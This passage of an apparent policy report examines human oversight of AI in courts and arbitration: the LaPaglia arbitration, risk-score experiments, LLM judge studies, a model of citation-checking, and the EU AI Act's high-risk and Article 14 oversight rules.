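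Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when it doesn't produce such obvious errors. John LaPaglia tried to prove such reliance after losing an arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game store Steam. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, issued a 29-page award over the winter holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to cancel the award.

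LaPaglia alleged that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI. The award contained facts that were not in the record, including some about the gaming company Roblox. Saydah had also allegedly mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish the award before a trip. A clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer asked ChatGPT who had written the Roblox paragraph. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), ChatGPT answered that features such as awkward phrasing and redundancy suggested AI.

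ChatGPT's opinion is almost worthless as evidence, since people write awkwardly too. The facts from outside the record matter more. Saydah might have known them without AI, but LaPaglia still could not respond to them.

The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without reaching these allegations. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions. LaPaglia's petition raised no question of federal law and did not meet the $75,000 threshold for federal cases between citizens of different states. That threshold would also keep many of the AI arbitrator's small disputes out of federal court, so the losing party would have to challenge the award in state court.

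Saydah was one of the association's arbitrators. According to Bloomberg Government, the association advises arbitrators to use independent judgment, verify AI output and disclose their AI tools to the parties. If arbitrators follow this advice, parties can at least object before the award.

### Whether the arbitrator used their own judgment

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal has considered how much help an arbitrator may accept from a human assistant. In 1999 Peter Reynolds arbitrated a commercial dispute, assisted by Dario Milo, who was then completing his legal training. Milo recalls that he wrote the first draft of the award based on Reynolds's views and directions, and Reynolds then restructured it and made substantive edits. The losing company learned about the draft from Reynolds's detailed bill and argued that he had delegated the decision.

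The court upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But it held that an assistant may never take over the decision, and that the ultimate question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Parties who choose the AI arbitrator have clearly agreed to its help. It is less certain that the human arbitrator exercises their own judgment, because the AI analyses the issues first and the human then responds to its analysis. Reynolds, by contrast, told Milo what he thought, and Milo wrote it down.

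Suppose one arbitrator reads all 140 messages between the joiner and the owner, concludes that the owner accepted the later date, finds the same conclusion in the draft and signs it unchanged. A second arbitrator reads only the draft, finds it convincing and signs it. The first passes the South African test and the second probably fails it, but the parties receive identical awards.

The association's procedure gives arbitrators several chances to think independently, since they work on the issues and the analysis before receiving the draft. The rules also require them to act diligently and in good faith. But no rule expressly requires them to read the original submissions, or to form a view before seeing the software's conclusions.

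A losing party would struggle to find out what the arbitrator had done. The parties never see the draft, and they agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. Reynolds's bill revealed his assistant's role, but an arbitrator paid a fixed fee doesn't need to submit an itemised bill. The association could make the review easier to prove by having arbitrators record a provisional view on each issue before they see the analysis, and by logging which documents they open and what they change.

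California law goes further than the South African test. The state's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The law forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. A preliminary decision by AI seems to be part of that process, although the association says only the human arbitrator decides the case. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the AI arbitrator.

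ComplexDiscovery notes that the bill does not specify what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, so the law may face a challenge.

### How much control agreement can provide

Consent provides the most control when both sides give it after the dispute has begun, because they know what is at stake and either can insist on ordinary arbitration. They can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory. Milo argues that parties can always accept a larger role for AI, provided there is transparency and informed consent. To be informed, though, they would need to know how often the software makes mistakes and how often arbitrators correct them.

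This kind of agreement is also hard to get. The café's owner gains from every week the joiner goes unpaid, so has little reason to choose a faster process. Quinn Emanuel cites the need for both sides' consent as one reason the service had issued no awards by March 2026.

The obvious way to increase use of the AI arbitrator is to get consent earlier, through a clause in the contract, which the association already allows. But a small subcontractor who needs the work will probably sign the main contractor's standard form, and consumers and employees usually cannot negotiate such a clause. Lawyers for workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

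The current rules offer some protection by sending a case to ordinary arbitration if the respondent does not agree to the AI process. But a case follows the version in force when someone files it, and only the association can interpret the rules. The association could therefore remove this protection after a person signs a contract but before a dispute begins.

A company with many similar disputes may also be better placed to test its arguments before filing. The association sells a Resolution Simulator, which, according to Quinn Emanuel, uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator to predict an outcome from one party's submission. If the two respond alike, a contractor could try several versions of an argument and file the one that works best. A subcontractor with a single claim could do the same, but the contractor can spread the cost over many cases and learn from each.

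Horton explains that American judges can cancel an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and he doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough. An American party with an award like Jeanniot's might therefore have to accept it. This is a familiar drawback of arbitration, but AI makes it worse because one software fault could affect many awards. The association keeps each case confidential, so the losing parties would struggle to discover that they had the same problem.

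The association would be best placed to notice problems, but it develops, tests and sells the tool. It also maintains the list from which the software picks the human arbitrator. A party can object to an arbitrator for reasons such as bias, but cannot choose one. An arbitrator who keeps rewriting drafts would expose the tool's faults to the organisation that provides the work. The association has a reason to correct such faults, because they could damage its reputation, but the rules free both it and the arbitrator from liability for mistakes. Garfield, by contrast, had to satisfy an outside regulator and must carry insurance.

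SB 574 adds some outside supervision by requiring California's State Bar to set up procedures for investigating complaints against the arbitration providers it certifies, but certification is voluntary and the complaint proceedings are confidential. The EU AI Act goes further by classifying some AI tools for dispute resolution as high-risk. An independent auditor with access to the drafts could compare them with the signed awards and the parties' submissions across many cases, which no party can do from a single award.

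## Risk scores, experiments and whether human review catches errors

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing when a machine is wrong. American judges faced this task before language models existed, when they began receiving computed scores of how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Experiments with these scores are still some of the best evidence on how well people review a machine's advice.

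### Written warnings about a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk by comparing them with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

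Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not challenge the score because Northpointe, which made COMPAS, kept its method secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his gender into account. In July 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments (*STATE of Wisconsin, Plaintiff–Respondent, v. Eric L. LOOMIS, Defendant–Appellant*, FindLaw). Loomis could not check how much each answer counted toward the score, but the court reasoned that he could check the answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him.

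The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that:

- the company has kept its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk
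- nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The ruling added oversight after COMPAS was in use. The corrections department had chosen it for the whole state in 2012, and the ruling left the program unchanged and its workings secret. The warning gives judges reasons to discount the score but no way to work out by how much.

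Loomis's report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing, and the judge cited them. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, partly because the judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. That may be true, but nobody can rerun the hearing without the scores to check.

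One justice, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the program works, and the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Another justice stressed that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. When a judge mentions both the score and the criminal record, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the judge relied on the score or only considered it.

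No study appears to have measured whether the warnings changed any sentences. Researchers could test this by giving some judges the report with the warning and others the same report without it.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, also in Wisconsin, did run a randomised trial of a different score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Shortly after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether the person can go home on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must deposit cash bail. The PSA rates the person's risk of missing court and of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violence. A formula combines these ratings with local policies to recommend a decision. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the PSA in a random half of hearings.

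Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA shifted decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of everyone in the PSA group went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

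Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. People with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the commissioner could learn little from the score. They also estimate that the choice of bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that is right, even a perfect score could not have improved the results much.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial, to estimate whether the PSA made bail decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment gets around this problem.

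For example, each half of the trial might contain 100 people, of whom an unknown number, N, would behave well on a signature bond. Without the score, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 75 people, and 15 of them misbehave. The errors are those 15 plus the N − 60 people who would have behaved well but had to pay, or N − 45. With the score, 71 people get signature bonds and 13 misbehave, so the errors are 13 plus N − 58, which is also N − 45. Because people were assigned to the halves at random, N is about the same in both and cancels out of the comparison, so the score changed some decisions but not the number of errors.

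The real data gave a similar result, with no significant change in the error rate. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found little overall effect. The commissioner's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when the commissioner could not see it and in 24% when it was shown. When they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher, and following it every time would have put more people on cash bail unnecessarily. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioner when the researchers gave it the same information.

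Human discretion therefore seems to have protected people from a harsh tool, but seeing the tool's recommendations did not make the commissioner better at choosing which ones to reject. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the human over the PSA alone only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear.

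### How people use a score

Laboratory experiments can vary how people receive a score, which courts can rarely do. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 Americans online in 2019 to read 40 short profiles of real defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. A court had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew whether each had done so.

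One group worked without a score. The other groups saw a score in one of five ways: as a plain number, as an answer already filled in, with an explanation, with the true outcome shown after each estimate, or only after making their own estimate, which they could then revise. Having people make their own estimate first gave the most accurate predictions, in this experiment and in a parallel one on loans. Showing the score and then the true outcomes did not make predictions reliably more accurate than giving no score.

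Each prediction earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. Always answering 50% would earn 0.75. Participants averaged 0.768 and the risk score averaged 0.803, so neither did much better than that. In every group, participants could not judge how accurate the score was, and they did not rely on it more when it was right. They also responded to it in racially biased ways. If judges have the same difficulty, a written warning that a score may be inaccurate will not help them much.

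A risk score can also change a decision without misleading anyone about the risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) distinguishes estimating a risk from deciding how much it should count. A judge, for example, has to weigh the danger of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores assume that the scores improve the estimate without changing how much weight judges give it.

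In an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, risk scores changed how much participants cared about risk. Those who made bail decisions reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Those who decided on government home improvement loans became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid. Checking the accuracy of each score would not have corrected this change in how participants weighed risk.

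Judges may behave differently from laypeople in an online experiment, who have no legal training and whose decisions don't affect anyone's liberty. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges share many of the same biases, and argue that laboratory tests can reveal some problems before a government adopts a tool. Evidence from real use often comes too late to help the people affected. In Dane County, the final results came out four years after the last case entered the trial.

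Risk scores sometimes help. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which some child protection teams could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which referrals to investigate. Racial disparities in harm among children with low scores were smaller when teams could see the scores. Results from one kind of decision may therefore not apply to another.

### Judges and language models

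Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner discussed this experiment and also discussed another on choice of law, the rules that determine which place's law applies. AI again followed the law strictly, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

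GPT-4o is an old model, and a simulated appeal lacks much of what a judge sees in court. It is also unclear whether the judges or GPT-4o did better. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Posner and Saran themselves caution that departing from the rules can be one of a judge's strengths, and that GPT decided the case much as law students had.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Less variation would help defendants whose sentences now depend on which judge they get, but a model can also be consistently too harsh. The study measures accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which could also be wrong.

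These experiments compare judges with models and do not test how well judges review a model's work. A trial in Pakistan comes closer to testing that. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in using it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

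Judges who received the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases, with an increase of 1,848 a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality held steady or improved.

The JudgeGPT trial is the best evidence so far that judges can work faster with a language model without an obvious loss of quality. But appeals miss any error that no litigant challenges, and a well-written judgment can still cite a case that doesn't support it. The trial did not measure how many of JudgeGPT's mistakes the judges caught.

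A medical study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) measured automation bias more directly. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI's help. That figure is a share of their errors, not of all their diagnoses, and reading scans takes different skills from checking legal arguments. Still, the study shows that trained professionals can make a large share of their mistakes by following a machine.

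### Checking 200 citations

How many errors a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the tool is wrong, and published error rates go out of date quickly. Magesh and colleagues' results for legal research products date from 2024 and are now out of date. Later tests by Liu and colleagues and by Das and colleagues also included models that are now old. The numbers below are therefore assumptions, not estimates for any product.

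Suppose a tool drafts a filing with 200 citations, and 10 of them (5%) are false or do not support the argument. A reviewer spends three minutes on each citation, or 10 hours in total, and catches 80% of the errors on average, so about two reach the court. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, they will catch all 10 in only about 11% of such filings (0.8^10).

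Now the supplier improves the tool, and only 0.5% of citations are wrong. The table shows what happens if the reviewer is as careful as before and if the catch rate falls by half. The review takes 10 hours in every row.

| Tool's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors in the draft | Errors left | Hours of review per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
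| 0.5% | 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 25 |

The better tool leaves fewer errors in each filing even if the reviewer becomes half as effective, but the review catches far fewer errors. In the last row, the firm pays for 25 hours of a lawyer's time to catch one bad citation, so a manager will be tempted to cut the review time.

There are good reasons to expect the catch rate to fall. With an error rate of 0.5%, about 37% of filings contain no errors, so a reviewer can do several careful checks and find nothing. People who search X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Checking citations is a different task, but it also requires people to keep looking for something they seldom find. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, similarly argues that people's ability to override a system weakens when the system is good.

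The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. A better tool might stop inventing cases but still cite a real judgment for a point the court did not decide. A reviewer can find an invented case in seconds, but may have to read 30 pages to find a misused one. Three minutes would then be too little, even for someone paying full attention.

Rare errors can still add up if people use the tool more. If the improved tool lets the firm produce 10 times as many filings and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, two reach the courts, the same number as before. If reviewers catch only 40%, six do, so judges see three times as many bad citations from that firm even though each client is safer.

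### What improves checking

In Green and Chen's experiment, people made better predictions when they formed a view before seeing the risk score, though they still couldn't tell when the score was wrong. Judges could therefore record a provisional decision before opening an AI draft, as could the AI arbitrator's human reviewers. This takes time because the judge has to read the file first, so it suits a disputed custody case better than an undefended claim for an unpaid invoice.

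A lawyer checking citations could follow the same order by reading the cited judgment before the draft, writing a line on what it decided, and then comparing that line with the sentence in the draft. A lawyer who reads the draft first already has the draft's version in mind and may accept a passage that seems close enough. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on lawyers.

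Software can make this easier by keeping the original text in view. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, showed 22 legal professionals several prototypes, including one that fades a document's less important words instead of summarizing it. A reader can skim the document and still notice if the program has faded an important exception. The interviews recorded participants' opinions of the tools and did not measure how many errors they caught with them.

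Changing what people ask the tool to do may be more effective. In the Pakistani trial, the specific training led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues explain that answers to such questions are harder to verify and more likely to contain hallucinations. A judge who asks for a clearer version of their own paragraph already knows what it should say. Summaries are less safe because they can leave out something important.

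Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer with two hours for the 200 citations could spend 36 seconds on each, or three minutes on each of 40. Checking 40 properly would catch only about 1.6 of the 10 errors on average. A firm could set a minimum time per citation or a maximum number of documents per day, but a bored reviewer can still spend three minutes looking at a page without reading it. Automatic lookups would remove the invented cases first, leaving more time for the real ones.

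A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each catches 80% of the errors, together they miss 4% (20% of 20%), so on average 0.4 of the original 10 errors remain instead of two. But this doubles the cost of review, and the calculation fails if both reviewers find the same false citation convincing. It also fails if each relaxes because the other is checking, as may have happened at Sullivan & Cromwell. To keep the reviews separate, a firm could hide the first reviewer's marks from the second and have both report their findings before they talk.

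Institutions can test whether human review works by planting errors. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. A law firm could insert 20 false citations into drafts over several months, keep a list of them, and block each filing until someone had removed any it contained. If a reviewer finds 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%. If the same reviewer also finds seven real errors, there were probably about 10 real errors in total, of which about three got through.

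With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted errors must also be as hard to find as the real ones. But without them, a firm with a very good tool could wait years to learn whether its reviewers were still paying attention. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may counter the tendency to miss rare errors. Feedback did little for Green and Chen's participants, but one defendant's behaviour is weak evidence of whether a 30% estimate was right. By contrast, a reviewer who misses a false citation has clearly made a mistake and can learn why.

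### When the machine is more accurate than its reviewer

A reviewer can correct the tool's errors or miss them, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. As the tool improves, this becomes a greater danger than missed errors.

Suppose software decides 1,000 undefended invoice claims and gets 20 wrong. A clerk reviews every decision, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 3% of the right ones. This removes 10 errors but adds about 29, raising the total from 20 to about 39. With an older tool that got 100 claims wrong, the same clerk would have corrected 50 errors and added 27, reducing the total to 77. Review increases errors with the more accurate tool because there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to overturn.

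Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If the tool's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *f* of its correct answers, then *c* × *e* must exceed *f* × (1 − *e*). With the better software, review would help only if the clerk overturned less than about 1% of correct answers.

Checking whether a citation is real passes this test easily. A lawyer who suspects that a case doesn't exist can look it up before deleting it, so *f* is close to zero. The risk is greater when the reviewer disagrees only because they have a different impression of the same facts.

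A court could keep the review but make it harder to override the software by mistake. It could require the clerk to identify a document or rule that the software missed, and send each proposed change to a second person. If that person accepts 80% of the good changes and rejects 80% of the bad ones, about 18 errors would remain, slightly fewer than with the software alone. The second person would need to review only 39 of the 1,000 cases.

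The court should not assume that the software is more accurate based only on its supplier's tests. In Dane County, the commissioner did better than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by avoiding unnecessary cash bail. Software that is right in 98% of all claims may still be wrong in most claims where the customer has already paid part of the bill. A clerk who overrides the software only in those claims would improve the results, even if the clerk is less accurate overall.

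Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count the errors. In the war crimes experiment, a judge who let sympathy for the defendant outweigh precedent was either making a mistake or showing mercy, depending on one's view of judging. Sentencing also has purposes other than preventing crime, as the court in *Loomis* recognised. When a judge overrides the software in such a case, the override may reflect a legitimate difference in values, and a rule that discouraged it would let the software's designers decide whose values prevail.

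Undefended invoice claims usually have a right answer, so the court can test whether its clerks improve the software's decisions. It needs to save the software's original decision on each claim, because it can't make the comparison from the final decisions alone. Experienced judges then decide a random sample of the claims without seeing the software's answer or the clerk's. If the software alone agrees with those judges more often than the reviewed decisions do, the review is making decisions worse.

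## The EU AI Act and the case for designing oversight in advance

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other AI with light rules or none. Some tools for courts and arbitrators count as high-risk, so their suppliers will have to design them to allow human oversight.

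### Which legal tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and justice. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to particular facts. Recital 61, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, justifies this high-risk classification by the possible effect on the right to a fair trial and the risks of bias, error and opacity.

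The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has proposed a more detailed boundary in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which separate searching from interpreting. Point 8(a) covers a program that reads the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply, but not a search engine that finds judgments by keyword. Software that drafts decisions on small claims or undisputed debts is also high-risk, so an EU court that used it for a claim like the joiner's would have to meet the full requirements, however small the sum.

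In Brazil, the risk class can depend on how a judge words a request, whereas in the EU it depends on the purpose for which the supplier offers the tool. A supplier cannot lower the class just by requiring a person to approve each output, because the Act makes human oversight a duty that comes with high-risk status.

Because the Act focuses on a system's purpose, a general chatbot does not become high-risk when one judge privately asks it to write a judgment. But if a court officially adopts the chatbot for that work, the court can legally count as its provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original supplier must then share its documentation, information about the system's known limitations, and technical access. The supplier is exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a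 high-risk one, so a court could take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them.

Point 8(a) extends to arbitration and other dispute resolution outside the courts if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, even if it binds only one side. An AI arbitrator like the American Arbitration Association's would probably be high-risk if an arbitration body used it in the EU, while a tool that helps a mediator suggest a voluntary settlement would not. For consumer disputes, separate rules from 2025 require the dispute resolution body to tell the parties about automated decision-making and give them a right to request human review of the outcome.

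Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk. The supplier must show that the tool only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for a later assessment. Tools that profile people are never exempt. The Commission's draft would exempt software that sorts incoming claims into categories such as contract or inheritance, but not software that recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. A supplier also cannot divide a tool into exempt parts if their combined output influences the decision.

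Suppliers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must record their reasoning before releasing the tool, and national authorities can ask to see it. They must also register the tool in an EU database, a requirement that the Digital Omnibus simplified but kept.

The Commission's final guidelines should treat chronologies that leave out case evidence the same way as summaries that select the key arguments from a hearing transcript. Under the draft, software that produces such summaries could be high-risk, but a tool that builds a chronology falls outside point 8(a) altogether, on the grounds that it organises the evidence without evaluating it. That reasoning is hard to defend when the tool includes only 20 of the joiner's 140 messages. Selecting them means evaluating which ones matter, and the judge may never see the message in which the café's owner accepted a later date.

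### A citation checker, a drafting assistant and a research tool

The draft's examples also appear in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, an online guide for suppliers and users. Neither version includes a citation checker, so the first row of the table uses the nearest example, a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the judge's draft missed.

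| Tool | User | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation checker | Judge, after writing a draft | Outside point 8(a), or exempt | Looks up sources, or improves work the judge has completed |
| Drafting assistant | Judge | High-risk | Applies law to facts and writes the reasons |
| Research tool | Law firm | Not high-risk under point 8(a) | Lawyers do not act on the court's behalf |

Each tool's class could change with its functions. A checker that only looks up whether a case exists resembles a search engine. If it also tells the judge whether the case supports the point, it interprets law, and its supplier would have to show that it only helps the judge improve the draft. A drafting assistant that only corrects a judge's style would be exempt. The research tool would become high-risk if its supplier also offered it to judges as a way to get suggestions on how precedents apply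 to their cases.

Tools used only by parties and their lawyers are therefore mostly not subject to the high-risk duties, although most of the known cases of invented citations involve these users. Garfield's software would fall outside point 8(a), as would a chatbot that drafts motions for someone without a lawyer. Treating lawyers differently from judges is defensible, because an opponent, a judge and sometimes a professional regulator can check a lawyer's filing, while a judge's order takes effect unless somebody gets it overturned. This reasoning is weaker for people without lawyers, who have no professional regulator and may be misled before any judge sees their case.

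### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's main rule on human oversight. Suppliers must provide high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. For a drafting assistant, this could mean telling judges how often test drafts misstated the law and in which kinds of case. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly, for example by opening the source behind each statement. They must be free to reject or override the output, but a judge has little freedom to reject a draft if the court's timetable allows no time to write another. They must also be able to stop the system. One judge can close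 a drafting assistant, but if an update makes it apply the wrong time limit, somebody needs the power to stop it in every court.

Article 14 requires the supplier to prepare this oversight before release, either by building the necessary measures into the system or by identifying measures for the user's organisation to carry out. This is advance design in a fairly strict sense, although the supplier has to build in a measure only "when technically feasible".

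The provision on automation bias is the least convincing. People can know about a bias and still have it, and in experiments with risk scores, people struggled to tell when the scores were wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can display a warning, but it doesn't control how much time a court gives judges to review each draft.

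When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger check than the Act sets for judgments drafted by AI, which do not require a second reader.

### The court's duties and the authorities that enforce them

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the practical side of oversight. For a drafting assistant, the deployer would be the court. As Bauer summarises, the deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. The Act also requires that these staff have the necessary support, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

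The court must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national authority. When the system helps to make decisions about people, the court must tell them that it is using the system. Under Article 27, a public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must cover how the body will arrange human oversight.

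The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for litigation. In the Indian insolvency case, the Supreme Court discovered that the precedents were invented almost two years after the tribunal's ruling. A court that deleted its logs after six months would have no record left of how such precedents had entered the judgment. Courts should keep their logs at least until the time for appeals has passed.

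National authorities enforce these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, each country must give responsibility for justice tools to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. These authorities may not affect judges' independence or interfere with their judicial work. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive control over many systems built by the maker of their underlying general-purpose model, but not over tools for the administration of justice.

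An authority could therefore order a supplier to correct a drafting assistant that leaves out evidence, but it could not order a judge to change a judgment. The boundary would be harder to draw if the authority asked for logs from a pending case, since the logs might reveal how the judge was reaching a decision. A court could reduce this problem by giving the authority test results and incident reports first, and holding back the logs of each case until that case had ended.

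Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of justice tools assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve a court tool before release. The Digital Omnibus notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III group for which outside assessors have a role. English solicitors' regulation was stricter in the case of Garfield, whose system an independent regulator examined for eight months. The EU system depends more heavily on authorities checking suppliers' claims after release.

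Those checks will be difficult. Bauer points out that a regulator can see whether a court assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot easily tell whether that person could catch and correct an error. A supplier and a court could have all the required documents even if the judge approved every draft without reading it.

### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include court tools. The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities.

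If a supplier releases a system before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installed a drafting assistant today and left its design unchanged could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the duties applied. A system meant only for private arbitration bodies would have no such deadline. These rules would also cover copies sold after December 2027, provided the supplier had released the same model of system earlier.

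This gives suppliers a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Much will depend on whether authorities treat replacing the underlying language model as a significant change in design. They normally should, since a new model can make different mistakes even if the interface stays the same.

Several other rules already apply. The Act's original bans took effect in February 2025, including one on predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Suppliers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though under the Digital Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Transparency duties, such as ensuring that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.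 National authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only when a country has set up its authority.

The guidelines on classification are also unfinished. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

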